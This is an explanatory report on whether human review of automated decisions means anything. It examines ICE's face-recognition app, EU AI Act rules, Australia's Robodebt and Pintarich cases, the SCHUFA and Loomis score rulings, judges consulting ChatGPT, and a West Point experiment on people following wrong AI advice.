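US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the street. An officer photographs a face or fingerprint, and the app checks it against government systems and returns the person's identity and immigration status. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* cites a government document stating that people may not decline a scan and that photos, even those of citizens, will be stored for 15 years. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats object in their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* that ICE deployed the app while it was still a beta version.

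In a statement in Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may then ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is an opposition politician's account, not a published instruction. It conflicts with the written policy of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from a privacy group and its allies, quotes the latest version of the policy they knew of, which forbids using face recognition as "the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions".

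If Thompson's account is accurate, ICE has gone further than the Detroit police did with Williams. Detroit's detectives failed to look for evidence against the match, whereas ICE officers may disregard such evidence when someone hands it to them. The app can also be wrong about immigration status in two ways. It may identify the wrong person, or it may identify the right person but retrieve an outdated record, such as one from before they became a citizen. Better face recognition would reduce only the first kind of error. Officers are right that a birth certificate has no photo and may belong to someone else, which is a reason to check it against other records before detaining anyone.

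### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has three provisions on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement.

Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act covers live identification by police in public places. It generally requires a court or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand, and it forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10) applies the same ban to searches of recorded images, such as the one that returned Williams's photo. Under Article 14(5), users of these systems may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Legislators may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider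 it disproportionate, so a European version of Mobile Fortify might be exempt.

Only Article 5(3), which took effect in February 2025, applies so far. The other two provisions belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that include law enforcement, according to the National Law Review and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

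The value of a second person's check under Article 14(5) will depend on what "separately verified" comes to mean. Suppose each examiner wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. But if they make mistakes on the same pairs of photos, because the two faces look alike, both may accept nearly one in ten. In Woodruff's case, three people in the police intelligence unit agreed on the lead. Having two people compare the same photos would satisfy a narrow reading of the article, but requiring one of them to check other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, would protect suspects better.

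### What "solely" leaves open

Most of these rules forbid police to act "solely" on a match, a word that also appears in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Read literally, this allows police to act if they have any other evidence, however weak, such as that the suspect lives in the same city or has a criminal record. A line-up is the most tempting addition because it looks like strong evidence. The European ban also covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect. An arrest surely has one, but adding a photo to a line-up probably does not, and by the time police seek a warrant they no longer rely solely on the match.

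Under a stricter reading, evidence would count only if police would not expect to find it when the match was wrong. A witness may well pick out an innocent lookalike, so the line-up in Williams's case adds almost nothing. Finding the stolen watches in his home would have been strong evidence, even if only the match had prompted the search, because an innocent lookalike is very unlikely to have them. Phone location records and work rotas would also count, and they can clear a suspect as well as incriminate one.

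The strict reading could leave some violent offenders free to attack again when police have only a clear photo and a confident victim. A match can also be far more likely to be right than the 4 per cent in the example. Suppose a theft took place in a locked building that only 100 people could enter, and police search just those people's photos with the same software. They would expect 0.001 false candidates and 0.9 correct ones, so a match would almost certainly be right. A rule against acting solely on a match treats that result the same as a match from a blurry image searched against a million licence photos.

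Such cases are probably rare. The calculation also uses a false-match rate for photos of reasonable quality, and a detective with a dark still from a security camera won't know the real rate. In the locked building, police could also spend an afternoon checking the door records and the staff rota before arresting anyone.

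## Robodebt: when a calculation became a legal demand

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt programme, now known as Robodebt, that asserted debts without a proper legal basis against about 433,000 people. The department asked no outside body before it told welfare recipients that they owed it money, whereas Detroit's detectives had to persuade a prosecutor and a magistrate before they could arrest Porcha Woodruff.

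### How the scheme produced a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The tax office held totals for longer periods, usually a year. According to Justice Beach in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the department spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and asked the person to explain any discrepancy. If they did not explain it, the department determined that they owed a specific sum, then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

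Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every time she reported zero.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (invented rates). A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut it by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated overpayment would be A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

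A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and claimed the same 13 payments without reporting his wages, really would owe A$5,525. His tax record would also show A$26,000, so any calculation that starts from the yearly total would give both people the same debt.

Averaging is therefore sound only if something else shows that the person earned a steady wage. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they used it alongside other information and usually with the recipient's agreement. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, said Robodebt assumed that many people on benefits had stable earnings all year, an assumption experts had long known to be false.

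### Why a case without AI matters for AI

Robodebt was simple automation whose central step was a division. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission that later investigated the system called it "extremely rigid". In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun points out that it was not technically an AI system, though he thinks the Commission's recommendations may still be relevant to regulating AI.

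A machine-learning model might estimate fortnightly earnings better than a flat average does, for instance by learning that people in some trades often have gaps between jobs. But it could not determine from a yearly total when the woman in the example lost her job. Its mistakes would also be harder to find, because hardly any recipient could retrace the workings of a large model, whereas anyone with a year of payslips could see what was wrong with Robodebt's arithmetic. The agency collected debts based on a faulty division for more than four years, so wrong estimates from a more sophisticated system could easily last as long.

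Sun summarised the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human reviewer would have helped only if they had more information than the software, because an official who saw only the averaged figure and the reported zero could not have resolved the discrepancy between them.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Whoever claims a debt ordinarily has to prove it, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt or pay, as the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* puts it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that this often meant finding bank statements and payslips from several years earlier. The department had the power to demand those documents itself. Its letters also did not explain how it had calculated the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections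 on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so people could hardly tell what they needed to disprove.

An agency can reasonably ask recipients about a discrepancy, since they know better than anyone when they worked, and a single payslip may settle the question. The department was wrong to turn a discrepancy into a debt when a recipient didn't answer, because silence added little or no evidence to the calculation. An unanswered letter is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to ignore it than people who don't. People who owe nothing may also fail to answer, because they have moved, they are ill, or their employer has closed and nobody can find the records.

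The department also charged penalties for failing to report income. Internal legal advice seemed to assume that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income, so one calculation served as proof of both the debt and the misconduct. The Royal Commission criticised the advice and called this assumption "extraordinary" in a passage of its report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia.

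### The warnings before and during the scheme

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's summary records a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from those staff had calculated by hand. The figure includes differences of any size, so it does not show how large the errors were or how many people owed nothing. It was still a strong reason not to send demands based on averaging alone.

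A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the policy and the legislation. In 2014 one of its lawyers advised that a debt derived from averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 another official there advised strongly against the proposal. Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who received his advice, later agreed that it was "unequivocal".

Human Services responded by changing how it described the proposal. Mark Withnell, a senior manager there, removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" and the reference to needing new legislation from a draft briefing for the minister. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The Royal Commission concluded that ministers who had not followed the proposal's development were likely to be misled.

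Officials removed the caveat deliberately in this case, unlike in the pickup alert, where it was lost through an oversight. The Cabinet committee then gave a kind of general approval without being told about the step that produced the debts. If ministers had been fully informed, they could have refused, but their consent could not have made the debts lawful, because the statute tied benefits to fortnightly income and only Parliament could change that.

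Once the scheme was running, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department carried on. The Commission considered that by early 2017 the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Instead, the government used the media to attack people who complained. By then the online component had failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and the scheme never delivered the promised savings.

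### Refunds and two settlements

The Commonwealth eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts, or about A$4,070 a person, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. It promised to withdraw the debts and refund the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) summarises a settlement that added A$112 million, including legal costs.

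The court's declarations in that case are more specific than the rules against acting "solely" on a face match. They invalidate a debt if the Commonwealth relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly wage. An official could not meet that test by adding an unrelated fact to the file, because the declarations specify what the other evidence must show.

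About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from the settlement. Most had also been sent a letter by the system, but staff had worked out their debts from records such as payslips and bank statements. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought their claims were weak. In his view, a faulty calculation could lawfully prompt an inquiry, as long as the debt was based on what the inquiry found.

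Murphy saw little to indicate that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Two years later, the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and disclosed the internal advice.

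The new evidence allowed the recipients' lawyers to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which applies to officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement with A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first. The settlement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness because a group member had died. Beach wrote that there are many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

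*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for the settlement and puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That exceeds the total debts the scheme asserted. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments by March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

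### The corruption investigation

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reports that the anti-corruption body thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that an investigation would not add value in the public interest. The Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission then examined the refusal, and the resulting *Inspector's Report into the National Anti-Corruption Commission's decision not to investigate referrals* (2024) focused on what the commissioner did after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six.

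An investigation that began in April 2025 produced new evidence. More than 40 witnesses took part, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). The commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 inquiry into the scheme. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, it made no such finding against the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

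Neither Withnell nor Wilson was referred to prosecutors. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### Pintarich: a letter that was not a decision

Robodebt sent letters demanding money that people did not owe. In another Australian case, a computer-generated letter appeared to forgive a debt, and the tax office later denied having made a decision.

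Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. The official handling his request entered some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter said the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office then demanded more than A$340,000 in interest.

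In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle everything. Two of them still ruled for the tax office, holding that a decision to waive the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had not made up his mind about the interest, so the letter expressed a decision that nobody had made.

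The third judge, Duncan Kerr, would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see it as a decision. He compared the official to someone who dictates a letter and signs it without reading it. That letter would still count, even if it came back with a mistake. If agencies could disown such letters because of what an official had privately thought, nobody could safely rely on them, including the bank, which might not otherwise have lent the money. The majority replied that such a situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted that, given how much agencies now depend on automated systems, and wrote that the idea of a decision as a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

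The majority's rule protects public money from typing errors, and Pintarich had some warning, since three statements of account sent before he paid showed that interest was still accruing. But an agency can correct a decision without denying that it made one. Kerr pointed out that the law sometimes allows officials to treat a seriously mistaken decision as void and make it again, an argument the tax office chose not to use. The agency would then have to show what was wrong with its decision. Kerr's approach is fairer to people who act on official letters, because they cannot know what an official was thinking. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

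If courts applied the majority's test to a scheme like Robodebt, a demand that no official had considered would not be a decision. Because Australian judicial review is largely about decisions, the person who received the demand might find that a court had nothing to set aside. The Robodebt declarations avoided this difficulty by treating the debts as decisions that the Commonwealth had not validly made.

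### Laws that make a computer's output an official decision

Parliament can settle the question by statute. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program can make a decision that stands as the agency's own. Such a law prevents an agency from disowning an output on the ground that nobody had thought about it. (The EU's highest court has asked a different question, whether a credit score can itself be a decision.)

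These provisions suit some decisions much better than others. A program can check whether a business name is taken by reading the full register, and a mistake is fairly easy to reverse. A debt for past benefits depends on what someone earned in particular fortnights, which the tax office's totals do not show.

According to BTW Media, the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 already provided for computer-made decisions under the control of the department's secretary. This provision did not make Robodebt lawful. A law can treat a program's output as the decision of a secretary who has the power to decide, but the debt still needs a legal basis and evidence.

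### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems.

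The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in its November 2023 *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. This committed it to little on automation, because the Commission had asked it only to consider new laws. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* also describes the commitment as one to consider legislation. The Attorney-General's Department has since consulted on both proposals in *Use of automated decision-making by government*.

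Other reforms have gone further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The budget recommendations include a requirement that spending proposals state whether they need new legislation and attach any legal advice on that question. If that rule had applied in 2015, Withnell's edits would have been much harder to hide from Cabinet.

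A general law on automation would also have to define what it covers. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a committee report, includes systems that only recommend a decision to a person or guide them through the facts. An agency could easily avoid a narrower law, limited to decisions made entirely by computer, by having an official click "approve" on each debt.

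Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt early, since any welfare lawyer could have seen the problem with dividing a year's income by 26. A right of review would have done less. Recipients already had one and often won, but officials could treat each defeat as a matter of one person's refund. The Commission's recommendations on the tribunal would prevent this by having first-instance rulings with important legal conclusions published and requiring the agency to bring significant cases to senior officials' attention.

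## Risk scores in lending and sentencing: SCHUFA and Loomis

The Australian department that calculated the Robodebts also demanded the money, so it could hardly claim to have given only advice. Companies that supply credit scores to banks or risk scores to criminal courts can make that claim, because a bank refuses the loan and a judge passes the sentence. Two courts have examined the claim, using quite different evidence. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered what lenders usually do with a low score. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court considered the reasons one judge gave for one sentence.

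### The ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

An organisation may still leave a decision entirely to software if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

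An organisation could apparently avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued more simply that it made no decisions.

### Why producing a SCHUFA score counts as a decision

To predict whether someone will repay a loan, SCHUFA looks at how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

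Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says the word may include "a measure", and the CJEU held that this was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for its effect, the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself an automated decision.

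The court applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, so it was largely irrelevant whether a bank employee had looked at the application. The bank's actions mattered only as evidence of how much the score affected OQ.

The court was concerned that people would lose legal protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to provide it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. If a bank employee had signed the refusal, Article 22 might not have applied to either company, even though the score had determined the outcome.

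Credit scores are still lawful under the ruling if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring was good enough for an exception to apply. That court had serious doubts, because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### How much reliance is "strong"?

The final ruling covers scores on which a third party "draws strongly". The court set no percentage, though refusal in "almost all cases" was clearly enough. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on what its customers do. If one bank refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores and another refuses 40 per cent, the same score would be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank and perhaps only advice when it sends it to the second.

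That may seem unfair to the agency, but it can ask its customers how they use its scores. It would also have a reason to want bank employees to be free to disagree with the scores.

A high refusal rate is also weaker evidence of reliance on the score than it looks. Applicants with low scores often have unpaid debts, so a careful employee who never saw the score would refuse many of them too. A better test is how often the bank refuses applicants with low scores whose files are otherwise good. If it refuses 95 of 100 such people, the score is very probably the reason. The CJEU did not need to address this because the German court had already assumed strong reliance in the question it referred.

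Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, and its reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. Software that ranks job applicants could be covered if the employer interviews only the top-ranked ones. But a separate EU directive governs police and criminal courts, so the ruling would not directly cover a European version of the score in the Wisconsin case.

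### What the person is entitled to know

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company believes some of this is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

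A complicated formula would not meet this standard, since few customers could use it. The court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company tells CK that she would have passed had she lived at her address for two years instead of three months, she can check whether it has her address right, but she still cannot tell whether a recent move is a good reason to refuse someone a phone.

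### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the rewrite could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the rewrite.

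The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, soon revived part of the idea. It keeps the prohibition but clarifies in the preamble that, under the contract exception, an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a human could have made it. A draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one.

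The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks on the final law can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so Article 22 has not changed yet.

If the April wording became law, a lender could let software refuse an application even if an employee was available to assess it. Applicants could ask for a person to intervene only after the refusal, and some would not ask, just as some people never answered Robodebt's letters.

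### Loomis and the COMPAS score

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that he also pleaded no contest to taking the car.

Loomis's pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. At a later hearing, Horne said he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same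 sentence without them.

Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He could not test their accuracy because the vendor kept the method secret. The scores described groups of offenders, whereas he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the scores, although he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. Under the later Dun & Bradstreet standard, he would probably also have been entitled to learn how a different answer would have changed the result.

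The court ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* lists the permitted uses: a judge may treat the score as one factor in diverting an offender from prison, assessing whether they can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the terms of that supervision.

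These permitted uses overlap with the forbidden ones. If a judge decides, partly because of a high score, that a man cannot be supervised safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison. Diversion raises the same problem. Suppose two men commit the same crime, have similar records and are both heading for prison. If the judge diverts the one with a low score and sends the one with a high score to prison, the score has determined which of them is locked up.

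The rule makes more sense if a judge first decides, without the score, that prison is justified, and then uses the score only to look for a reason for leniency. An error in the score would then sometimes deprive an offender of a chance of leniency, but it would never send anyone to prison who did not already deserve it on other grounds. Horne instead used the score as one of his reasons for ruling out probation.

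### Can anyone tell that a score was not decisive?

*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the vendor equivant, stresses the finding that other independent factors supported the scores, so that the scores were not determinative. But a factor can support a sentence without having been the reason for it. Two judges might each send a burglar to prison and write that the offence was serious, his record was long and his score was high. Without the score, one would still have chosen prison, while the other would have chosen probation. Because their written reasons are identical, an appeal court would uphold both sentences or overturn both.

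Horne may well have been right that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, but his statement does not prove it. He made it after seeing the scores and while defending his sentence, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. The Wisconsin court had the same difficulty as the Australian judges in Pintarich's case, who had to rely on what an official had privately concluded.

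A COMPAS score also does less to "corroborate" a sentence based on criminal history than it appears to, because the score itself uses that history. A judge who cites both partly counts the same convictions twice, though the history can still justify the sentence on its own.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but an outside observer can't tell considering the score from relying on it whenever the judge agrees with the score.

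Having judges write down a provisional sentence before they open the risk score would help more than better wording, because any later change would be on record. This takes a few minutes, but a judge who has committed to a sentence may ignore a score that should have made them reconsider.

Researchers could also compare offenders on either side of a cut-off. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and scores of 8 or more count as high risk. In an invented example, 50 per cent of offenders who score 6 go to prison, as do 54 per cent of those who score 7 and 70 per cent of those who score 8. If the earlier trend had continued, the last figure would be about 58 per cent. The "high" label probably accounts for the other 12 points, which means it affected the outcome in about 12 of every 100 cases at that score, though the comparison can't identify which ones.

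### Whether written cautions help

The court also required any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score to carry written cautions. CloudNine, a legal technology company, quotes cautions that the vendor keeps the weighting of factors secret, that nobody had yet checked COMPAS against Wisconsin's population, and that the tool needed constant monitoring as populations changed. Another caution was that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

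Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could follow the court's instructions. He said that, all else being equal, an offender with a high score will be much less likely to avoid prison. A randomised trial of pretrial risk scores, also in Wisconsin, gives some evidence of how judges respond to them, but it did not test the court's instructions.

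There is good reason to expect little from the warnings. They are the same for every offender, so they can't help a judge identify which scores are wrong. Nor can a judge tell from them whether to adjust a score up or down. If nobody has tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, its scores there may be too high, too low or about right, and a judge who takes the warning seriously has no better number to use. Most judges will probably stop reading the warnings after seeing them a few times.

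A caution about how the particular offender was scored would be more useful. If the report showed that Loomis would have been rated medium risk had he answered one question about his friends differently, his lawyer could dispute that answer and the judge could decide how much it should count. Wisconsin could not require such a caution while the vendor kept its weights secret, unless the state stopped using the product.

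### Judges who consult ChatGPT

A COMPAS score appears in a labelled section of a report, whereas a chatbot can give a judge fluent legal prose to copy straight into the judgment. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a Colombian judge, ruled on whether the family of an autistic boy should be exempt from paying for his appointments, therapy and transport. He asked ChatGPT legal questions about the boy's rights and included both the questions and the answers in his reasons. La Página quotes him as saying that judges could use such tools to help with drafting, but that the aim was not to replace judges.

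Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case because of doubts about where the final decision had come from, according to Lexir (2024). The court held in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024) that ChatGPT had not taken over the judge's role, because he had used it after reaching and justifying his decision, but said that judges must disclose their use of AI and verify its output. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the judiciary, then published a guide to the judgment, which the court had ordered it to circulate to every court in the country.

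The Colombian court therefore asked whether Padilla had decided before he consulted the chatbot, which is easier to prove than whether its answers influenced him. But the order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of the order of events, since a judge can write the sections in any order. Timestamped chat logs, compared with saved drafts, would be much better evidence. If Padilla had decided first, the answers added little to his reasons, since he could have left out any that contradicted his decision.

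Some court authorities have since written firmer rules. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court in India issued a policy that forbids judges in its district courts from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. Courts must also record each use of AI and how a person checked the result. Brazil's National Council of Justice, in its Resolution 615 of 2025, allows courts to use generative AI as an aid but not to make decisions without a judge's review. The resolution also bars courts from basing decisions on software that predicts reoffending, which would rule out Horne's use of COMPAS.

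Kerala's ban is the clearest of these, but it could be hard to apply to summaries. A judge who reads an AI summary of 400 pages of testimony still makes the finding himself, but the summary may omit testimony that would have changed his mind. An appeal court could at least learn from the required record that he had used a summary.

### Four tests of reliance

The two score cases and Article 22 offer four ways to decide whether advice has become the decision.

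| Test | Where it comes from | What it asks | How a decision-maker could pass while following the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole basis | GDPR Article 22 | Did a person take any real part? | Have someone sign |
| Strong reliance | SCHUFA | Does a low score nearly always lead to refusal? | Depart from the score now and then |
| Determinative weight | Loomis | Would the result have been different without the score? | Say that it would not |
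| Independent reasons | Loomis | Do other reasons support the result on their own? | Find the reasons afterwards |

The tests can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. Suppose a court sentences 100 offenders with high scores and imprisons 90, but would have imprisoned only 75 of the 100 without the scores. In every case, the judge's written reasons cite the offence and the offender's record, which would be enough to justify prison.

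All 90 sentences pass the sole-basis test, because a judge imposed each one, and they also pass the test of independent reasons. Under the strong-reliance test, the 90 per cent prison rate suggests that the score is deciding most cases, although 75 of these people would have gone to prison without the score. Only the test of determinative weight identifies the 15 who went to prison because of the score, and nobody can apply that test by reading the judgments.

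The independent-reasons test is still worth having because it ensures that nobody goes to prison on a score alone, and an offender can appeal if the stated reasons are poor. The strong-reliance test suits a regulator better than an offender, since a regulator can demand figures on thousands of cases. An offender who appeals usually has only his own file, and the 15 can be identified only by comparing files.

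## Experiments on whether human approvers catch machine errors

An experiment can show whether advice changes a group's decisions, because the researcher controls who sees the advice and sometimes whether it is right. By contrast, nobody can tell from a judge's written reasons whether a risk score changed the sentence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few such experiments on a military population, comparing cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public.

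### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets identified aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. (One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong.) In most rounds, an adviser then gave its identification, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, how well tested they said it was, and whether its advice was right.

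The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI identification in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated switching rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

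The study also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the fatal case of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials respectively.

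These two figures are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they report 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets with AI advice in 44 per cent of five easier rounds would have had only about 519 trials in all, including those where the AI agreed with them, so the aversion figures probably include many people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed.

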